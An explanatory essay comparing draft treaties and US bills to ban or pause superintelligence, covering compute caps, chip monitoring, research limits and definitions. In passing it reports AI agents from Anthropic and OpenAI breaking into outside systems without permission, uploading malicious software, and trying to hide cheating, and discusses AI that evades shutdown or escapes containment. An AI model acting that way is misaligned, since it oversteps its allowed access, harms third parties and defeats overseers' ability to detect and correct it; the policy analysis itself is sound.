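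People can take weeks to interpret a warning after they notice it. Even the companies' own explanations changed. In July, Anthropic thought that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. It had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

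These incidents show that capable agents can do harm nobody intended, but they don't show how close AI is to a sudden jump to superintelligence. They may also have been unusually easy to detect. Anthropic says its models never tried to hide what they had done, yet the company missed one break-in for about seven months. An AI that hid its actions might go undetected for even longer.

Rai reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This is a forecast, but if he is right, the world has already been warned, and a halt that took a year to take effect would come too late.

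### Does gradual progress remove the need for a ban?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call an unprecedentedly fast takeoff "decently likely", but their case for a ban does not depend on it. They think a slow takeoff would give humanity more chances to stop but would not make it any safer to continue.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That pace would give people time to discover what goes wrong and change their rules and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, than in restricting who can develop AI.

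The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. When one of Anthropic's models uploaded malicious software to a public library, the library's automatic defences removed it in about an hour, although 15 systems had already run it. But the models did all this during testing. Slow adoption by customers, which limits the harm from AI that people choose to use, offers no protection against AI that escapes its developer's tests.

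Scher and colleagues also doubt that society can rely on building defences and adapting. They suggest that some technologies, such as biological weapons, may favour attackers. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might be able to attack important computer systems before anyone had secured them. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Their examples make this plausible but hardly justify such confidence. Still, people can adapt only if they survive the first serious failure, and surviving smaller ones doesn't guarantee that they will.

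## Which developments would the draft treaties prohibit?

Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence without waiting for a clear warning has to decide which earlier steps to forbid. The idea of giving up a technology in advance is older than today's AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued for it in his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He most feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves and spread out of control. His remedy, which he called "relinquishment", was to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

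In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), a survey of other people's proposals, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy considered two ways of relinquishing AI, outlawing AGI and restricting computer hardware. They thought neither was viable, partly because they knew of no precedent for permanently giving up such a general and useful technology.

The recent drafts avoid part of this objection because none would ban advanced AI permanently. Hardware has also become easier to restrict. Leading models now need thousands of specialised chips, and one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

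Precedents are scarce. Scher and colleagues cite an international ban on lasers designed to blind people, but they admit it isn't meant to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or building one by accident. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that no army has produced cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible. But armies made that choice themselves, and he concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

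### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Like *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the agreement relies in practice on limits to training, chips and research.

It counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters as training, including small later changes. The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses. The times below are for 16 H100 chips, the largest group that anyone could own without monitoring.

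| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Over 10²³, if the run modifies an existing model | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

Before a training run in the middle range, the developer would have to show the authorities its code and data, and it could use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. This would apply in every member country, so a French university could need permission from Washington and Beijing. If the model showed worrying abilities, the authorities could order a pause.

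The ban would cover models that were already common in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. All three were near the frontier when they were released, and anyone can download them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

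Many narrow systems would fall far below the limit. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold needed only a hundred-thousandth of the operations used for GPT-4, and no model trained by March 2025 had reached 10²⁷ operations. AlphaFold must therefore have used fewer than 10²² operations, so its developers could have trained it without asking for permission.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a low limit on training compute partly because methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could train a model as good as R1 with 10²⁴ operations after about 15 months.

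Arms-control treaties have used similar proxies. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, and countries scrapped dozens of large warships. But displacement indicates a warship's power much better than the size of a training run indicates a model's, because AI methods change so quickly.

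### What would happen to existing models?

People could keep using models trained before the agreement, even those above the limit. Scher and colleagues consider it impractical to withdraw models that people have already downloaded. They would instead restrict further training to 10²³ operations, a fortieth of what R1 took. This limit would apply to each run, so a developer might try to improve an old model through a series of smaller runs. But any run above 10²² operations would still need approval, which inspectors could refuse.

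The agreement would also allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. The exceptions could cover supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The head of the agreement's technical body would judge which activities were safe, and either the United States or China could veto those judgments.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same limits on training but distributes power differently. It creates an international agency with a 15-member executive council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. An exception would require a two-thirds vote. If the agency did not respond within 30 days to a request to train a medium-sized model, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend its review. Under the MIRI agreement, no training run in this range could start without written approval. That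 would make it harder for a dangerous project to go ahead, but either of two rival governments could also block harmless research for political reasons.

### The limits on chips

A cap on training is hard to apply if nobody knows where the chips are, so each country would have to move every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into a monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals but many smaller organisations, since three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if kept in the same building.

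Private companies could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Large data centres would stay where they are, under inspection. The owner of a smaller group of chips might have to send them to a larger site and use them over the internet, as many companies already do with rented computers. But if inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

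Factories could go on making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips, though the United States and China could together limit yearly production. Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need authorisation to buy many other modern chips, including any made with 28-nanometre technology or better, because the factories and equipment for ordinary chips might help a country build its own supply of AI chips.

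### The limits on research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but their agreement does so because better methods could otherwise make the limit on compute useless. A discovery could also make it possible to build superintelligence with few chips, so the agreement covers approaches other than today's neural networks, such as copying the structure of the brain.

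It names four kinds of restricted research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise escape the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international research division, with a representative from each member country, would classify this work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to stop prohibited work, and could not fund it, teach it or allow anyone to publish it. The division could change the categories later. Scher and colleagues compare this to a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise.

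The agreement permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities. That boundary is hard to draw. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 as a way to translate between languages, and the design became the basis of today's general-purpose models. An official reviewing a proposal for that research might well have approved it as a specific application.

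The drafters' notes are also broader than the article they explain. The article restricts methods that would "significantly" increase ability or "dramatically" reduce compute, but the notes refer to all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A small improvement in efficiency would probably be legal under the article but illegal under the notes. The research division would have to settle this, and its decisions would determine much of the ban's scope.

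In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits on training, chips or research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by contrast, a majority of a 15-member council could keep the change in force, so neither country could block it alone. Majority rule would make it easier to respond to a sudden discovery, but it might make the two countries less willing to join.

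### AI that does the research

The MIRI agreement would require governments to stop prohibited research whether a person or a machine carried it out, and it has no separate rule against AI that builds AI. Existing models could continue to run. Scher and colleagues write that checking whether a model is doing dangerous research is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much.

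That judgement is now out of date. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If the agreement took effect now, its exemption for existing models would cover systems that already do much of the work it seeks to prevent. Nobody could legally use them to train a large successor, but people could still use them to look for methods that made a smaller one more powerful. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor what people ask these models to do, which the drafters hoped to avoid.

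### When the ban would end

The agreement has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues expect that the ban might last for decades, and they suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Researchers have solved problems in AI alignment successfully for years.
- Experts broadly agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against the misuse and spread of powerful AI.
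- A cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to develop it.

Governments could also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power before they lifted the ban.

These conditions leave a lot to judgement. The draft doesn't specify how many years of success are enough, or how many experts must agree. Since the executive council can only act by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied. That suits anyone who thinks ending the ban too early would be fatal, but people the ban disadvantages have no assurance that it will end.

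### A simpler treaty from 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ operations two years earlier. Developers using between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and good information security. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²¹ operations in about 18 hours, so the rules would apply to fairly small projects.

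This treaty is much shorter than the MIRI agreement and in some ways stricter. It bans possessing and using systems above 10²⁴, as well as developing them, and its main obligations contain no exception for existing models. Taken literally, it would force people to stop using DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and every model trained with more compute, including most of the leading systems of the past few years. That would remove the danger from existing models, but it would burden their users far more than the MIRI agreement would.

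Miotti's draft treaty would also ban AGI and superintelligence, no matter how much compute they need. He defines AGI as AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. This ban would cover a dangerous system trained below the compute limit, but enforcing it would require agreement on whether a system was AGI. People disagreed about that when OpenAI declared "the AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra.

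The treaty does not ban research into algorithms. Governments would meet at least once a year to reconsider the limits, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve. At the rate of progress assumed above, they would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep blocking the same systems. If a breakthrough came soon after one meeting, governments might not respond until the next. An international agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build AGI and superintelligence safely.

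### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre is a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. He believes the greatest danger comes from systems that combine three properties. Autonomy means a system can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Generality means it can do many kinds of work, including some it was not specifically trained for. Intelligence means it matches human experts at what it does best.

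Of the three properties, AlphaFold has only intelligence and GPT-4 has only generality. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would let developers continue to build systems like these, with more rules for any that combined two of the properties. He defines AGI as a system that is strong in all three. The developer of such a system would need approval before training it and would have to guarantee strict limits on the risk before releasing it.

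Aguirre would also make developers liable for any harm such a system caused, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. He hopes that companies would choose not to build AGI until they could control it. His rules are less absolute than his talk of closing the "gates" to AGI suggests, because a company that met the conditions could still get permission.

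Rules that Aguirre wrote in 2025 to keep developers well short of AGI might already apply to AI that companies sell today. Leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a week and solve mathematical problems that only experts could attempt, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. A strict regulator could conclude that these models are strong in all three properties.

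To prevent superintelligence, he relies on outright caps on compute:

| | Developers must report | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁷ operations |
| Running | Above 10¹⁸ operations per second | Above 10²⁰ operations per second |

His cap on training is a thousand times as high as the one in the MIRI agreement. R1 and gpt-oss-120B would be illegal under that agreement, but under his rules their developers would not have to report training them. In March 2025, no existing model had used enough computation in training to reach his cap. If the largest training runs have continued to grow about fourfold each year, by November 2026 they were about ten times as large as in March 2025, so any company that had used more than 10²⁶ operations by then could now be over the cap.

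Aguirre counts compute more strictly than the MIRI agreement does. When one model produces training data for another, he counts the compute used for both. He also adds up the compute from successive rounds of training, so nobody could avoid the cap by splitting a large run into small ones.

His limit on running AI is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed. A company with a million of these chips could not use them all to run one connected group of AI researchers, because the calculations behind each researcher's results would count towards the same limit. But the count restarts when a person makes a significant change to what goes into the system, so companies and regulators would probably argue about how much human involvement was enough to restart it.

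Aguirre acknowledges that a cap on compute is imprecise and would have to be quite low to prevent AGI. In a footnote, he recommends banning AI that can improve itself without human help, but this ban is not among his main rules.

### A ban on particular abilities

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, bases its proposals on the abilities that would make AI uncontrollable. It aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first pass their own restrictions, then create international institutions to keep rivals from abandoning those restrictions. After that, researchers would work on a science of intelligence that could allow people to build powerful AI safely.

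The first stage would prohibit AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment they run in, and AIs whose abilities are unbounded or unpredictable. It would also require developers to limit general intelligence so that no system becomes superhuman across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre supports the plan but thinks it would need more political will than his own proposal, partly because all leading AI development would go through one international body.

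The first condition most directly addresses the feedback that could make a transition abrupt. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a reader doubted that this condition was worth including, arguing that the ban would protect against few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful.

The condition is hard to write well. Anthropic says that in more than 90 per cent of its research and development, AI does at least large parts of the task. A ban that covered an engineer asking Claude to correct a line of training code would disrupt almost all of that work. If the ban covered only AI that works entirely alone, it would have prohibited nothing at Anthropic in August 2026, because no work there was yet done that way. A useful rule would have to fall between these, perhaps by prohibiting research in which people no longer choose or check the experiments.

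The incidents of 2026 would make the condition on breaking out easier to justify, but it would be hard to apply, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of those incidents. A cap on compute applies even when nobody knows what the model can do.

### Which precursors each draft covers

Large training runs lead fairly directly to more capable AI, but nobody knows how large a run would produce superintelligence. Chips contribute less directly, since people use most of them for other things. Algorithm research usually helps a little at a time, though one discovery could bring years of progress at once. AI that builds AI is the most direct route to an abrupt transition if the improvements sustain themselves, but the three drafts that rely on compute limits focus less on it than on the size of training runs, which is easier to measure.

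| Precursor | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* | How directly it leads to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Banned above 10²⁷ operations | Its four conditions concern abilities | Fairly directly, but the amount needed is unknown |
| Chips | More than 16 H100s only at monitored sites | Governments report large groups of chips | Built-in controls and a limit on speed | Its four conditions concern abilities | Indirectly, by making large training runs possible |
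| Algorithm research | Partly banned, partly monitored | Allowed, but compute limits may fall | Allowed, but compute limits may fall | Banned where AI improves other AIs | Usually gradually, but a breakthrough could cause a jump |
| AI that builds AI | Covered only by the limits on research | No separate rule | Ban suggested if it improves itself without people | Banned | Most directly, if improvement sustains itself |
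| Autonomy | No separate rule | No separate rule | Strictest rules when combined with generality and intelligence | Bans AI that can break out | Indirectly, by letting AI do research unsupervised |
| Generality | Restricts research on general-purpose AI | Bans AI at human level across many tasks | Strictest rules when combined with autonomy and intelligence | Must stay below superhuman level | Necessary, but not enough without superhuman ability |

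## What bans have lawmakers and companies put forward?

Researchers and campaigners wrote the draft treaties, which so far bind nobody. In 2026, members of the United States Congress began writing their own bans. A bill that carries prison sentences has to define what is illegal and can't leave difficult definitions to a future committee, as a treaty can.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, over a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, as the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither the pause nor the moratorium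 happened.

In a second statement, published in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

The 2023 letter would have stopped a fairly definite activity for at least six months, whereas the 2025 statement names the feared result but doesn't specify which steps towards it should stop. Its conditions are also hard to test. Scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody had built, and public support might depend on how a pollster worded the question. Requiring public support goes further than the MIRI agreement, in which Scher and colleagues rely mainly on technical progress and expert agreement. The public could keep a ban in place after scientists no longer thought it necessary.

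Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, first tried to stop the construction of new data centres. In March 2026, he introduced a bill to halt it until Congress had passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, and the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). A halt would slow the growth of training compute, but companies could still train larger models on the chips they already had, and better algorithms would let them do more with those chips. If the transition is abrupt because AI does AI research, a moratorium on construction would do little to prevent it.

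### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a much broader bill on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Besides Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges, it quotes Meta's pledge to "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

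The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI. Congress would have to repeal the law to end the permanent ban, whereas the draft treaties and the 2025 statement all provide for an end to theirs. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, the ban would cover developing, deploying, owning or funding a superintelligence. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

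People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who don't make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

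Some of the people the bill would regulate support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), its chief executive wanted "a more measured approach".

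### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The earlier wording is from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording is from their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

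| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that fall short but are easy to modify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

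The September 3 wording describes AGI at least as well as superintelligence. It would ban any system that equals people across a broad range of tasks, and any weaker system that somebody could easily bring up to that level. Specialists have disputed OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra began "the AGI era", but the summary's definition did not require AGI, since "a broad range" of tasks is less than nearly all of them. Astra equals or surpasses most people in mathematics, programming and much else, so a prosecutor would have had a good case that the definition covered it.

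The later wording is narrower, since a system has to do better than people, and in most domains, but it still sets a lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, for example, describes AI that would surpass human abilities "in nearly all domains". The bill also doesn't seem to require a wide margin. A system that was slightly better than people in 60 per cent of domains and very poor in the rest would count as superintelligent under the bill, though it wouldn't even be an AGI.

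Whether existing models meet the later definition depends on how officials count domains. Suppose they list ten, and a model surpasses people in six of them: reading, writing, programming, algebra, geometry and statistics. Six is most of ten, so the model would be illegal. If the officials instead counted algebra, geometry and statistics as one domain called mathematics, the model would surpass people in four of eight, which is only half, so it would be legal.

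The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. Today's leading models might outperform the median person in most domains, but they would do much worse against the best specialist in each. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so these choices could determine whether the ban survives a legal challenge.

The alternative test, whether an AI could destroy or disempower humanity, has the same weakness as the similar definition in the draft treaties, because nobody could run it safely. The dropped word "undermining" would have made it far broader. An AI that could break into federal computer systems might undermine the government without coming close to overthrowing it, and Astra's hacking ability may be enough for that.

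### Banning precursors by their abilities

Existing models are more likely to fall under another part of the bill. According to Roll Call, that part would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01 also lists evading shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

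Some models have already shown several of these characteristics. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission and, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports, tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Deception is an especially broad category because any model that can bluff in a card game can deceive someone. A law that prohibited every system with this ability could make most general-purpose models illegal, however little compute their developers had used.

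The bill may be milder than that. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests supervision rather than an outright ban. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. But it can be hard to remove one ability without damaging others. For example, a model uses the same skills to find security holes as it does to repair them.

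The list does cover the feedback loop that could make the transition abrupt. Casar said the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says the bill targets models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The wording matters as much here as in *A Narrow Path*. A ban only on work done without human input would not have covered Anthropic's research in August 2026, but a ban without that condition could have covered nearly all of it.

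### How the pause would work

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a number that developers can check. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold each year. It is ten times as high as the cap in the MIRI agreement, so the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B could train those models again. The 16 H100 chips that people could own without monitoring under that agreement would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would affect almost only large companies.

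While the ban lasted, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one they hadn't yet released, according to The Standard. People could presumably go on using Astra and other models already on sale. But read strictly, the ban would stop a company from retraining one of these models to correct a dangerous fault. The MIRI agreement avoids this by permitting limited changes to existing models, though the larger ones would need approval. An exception for safety repairs would solve the problem, but somebody would have to check that the repair didn't also make the model more capable.

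The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president would appoint the department's head, so a president who opposed the law could rush out weak rules to end the pause, and one who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty. Meanwhile, developers could keep improving models just below the threshold. If algorithmic progress kept tripling the value of each operation every year, a model trained a year from now with just under 10²⁵ operations would be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ today. Lowering the threshold would prevent this, but that could not happen until the department had a head.

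After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. These requirements could matter more than the ban, because officials would examine each large model before anyone had to decide whether it was a superintelligence.

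### A bill against self-improving AI

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Human Control Over AI Act planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, who first summarised it for CNBC in late September. The Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

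For someone who accepts Garfinkel's distinction between sudden emergence and explosive aftermath, Khanna's ban is a better fit than a general ban. It would let a gradual rise to human-level ability continue while restricting the loop that might then cause an explosion. It also would not require deciding when a system has surpassed people.

A ban on AI models improving themselves is also hard to define. Companies today usually use one model to help build the next, as Anthropic does with Claude, and rarely have a model alter its own parameters. If the successor counts as a different model, the ban wouldn't cover this usual way of improving AI. If it counts as the same model, the ban could cover even routine help with programming.

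The licensing rules would cover part of this gap, because the agency would license the training and deployment of models whether or not AI had helped create them. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside each company and report directly to the agency, which would also regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or activity logs would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

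Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including METR and MIRI. METR measures what models can do, while MIRI wants to stop superintelligence altogether, and the bill looks like a compromise between the two. It would prohibit one precursor, except with permission, and regulate the rest.

In Britain, too, a bill seeks to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in September.

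### Slower development without a ban

Leaders of the AI companies have mostly supported slowing down if their rivals do too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and a legislative outline that Amodei published on 30 November also call for slower progress, but Amodei rejects a ban.

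His outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop its successor. The effect of the wait depends on how quickly companies produce new models. If all work on a successor needed the newest model, none of it could start until the wait was over.

| Time needed to develop a successor | Total with a 60-day wait | Total with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
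| 6 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
| 1 week | About 2 months | About 3 months |

At a pace of one model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. If AI could develop its successor in a week, the wait would make each cycle roughly ten to fourteen times as long. It would therefore slow development far more during an intelligence explosion than while progress was gradual. It would allow at most about six cycles a year, or four with the longer wait.

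A company could continue working on the successor with people and older models, so the delay would be shorter than the table shows. It could also make many small improvements and claim that none of them counted as a new model. And a limit on the number of cycles would not prevent a very large improvement within one cycle.

The wait would be most useful if people spent it looking for dangerous behaviour and could extend it when they found some. Even then, a fixed wait might be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its earliest known break-in, so a ninety-day wait would not have revealed it without better monitoring.

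Sanders and Casar want the United States to pause regardless of what other countries do. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

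### The Trump administration's position

President Trump opposes both a ban and a slower pace. In September 2026, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He described AI as a race with China that the United States was winning, and criticised what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it. His Executive Order 14409 rules out the mandatory licensing that Sanders, Casar and Khanna propose before companies can release new models.

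The administration does accept some oversight. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share their models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But the administration prefers to rely on existing regulators. In early September, two senior American officials helped present the G20 Carolina Principles, which advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI, Forkast reports. One of the officials, Michael Kratsios, said policymakers should not treat every new technology as the first of its kind.

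Trump told the General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. The change wouldn't affect a bill that defines its own terms, but voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence may now think it covers all AI.

### Polls and the November elections

Americans are worried about AI, but the best-known polling from the autumn does not show whether they want a ban. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in how they voted. Because the question combined two subjects, it would have counted people angry about electricity prices, people afraid of extinction, and people who chose a candidate because they wanted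 more data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which is clearer evidence of support for restrictions, but only on data centres.

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 53 per cent of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. This doesn't measure support for a ban on superintelligence, because people can have that concern and still want superintelligence, or fear superintelligence for other reasons. To measure support, a pollster would at least have to say what superintelligence is and whether the ban would affect the products people use now. Support might well change if the question also mentioned possible medical benefits or competition with China.

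The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. The next day, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, had also campaigned for a pause. The party's leaders have been less specific. Ted Lieu complained that Republicans had let the industry "run wild". Wilkins notes that it is uncertain whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. In early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the party as turning to the most serious dangers.

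As of December 2026, neither version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has become law. The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the commerce committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the oversight committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Khanna was still planning his bill when he described it in September, and Amodei's outline is only a proposal for lawmakers.

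Even a united Democratic majority could not enact a ban alone. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, including many Republicans. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees more room for agreement on rules that would make developers of the most advanced models assess and manage their risks, since members of both parties support such bills. These rules could give officials better information about the most capable models, but companies could still keep building them.

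## Could a ban be enforced, and could it make a later jump worse?

The American bills would mostly bind American companies, so a lasting ban on superintelligence would need other countries to join. Those countries would want proof that their rivals were obeying it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into finding the AI chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and making sure nobody misuses supervised chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

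### Finding the chips that already exist

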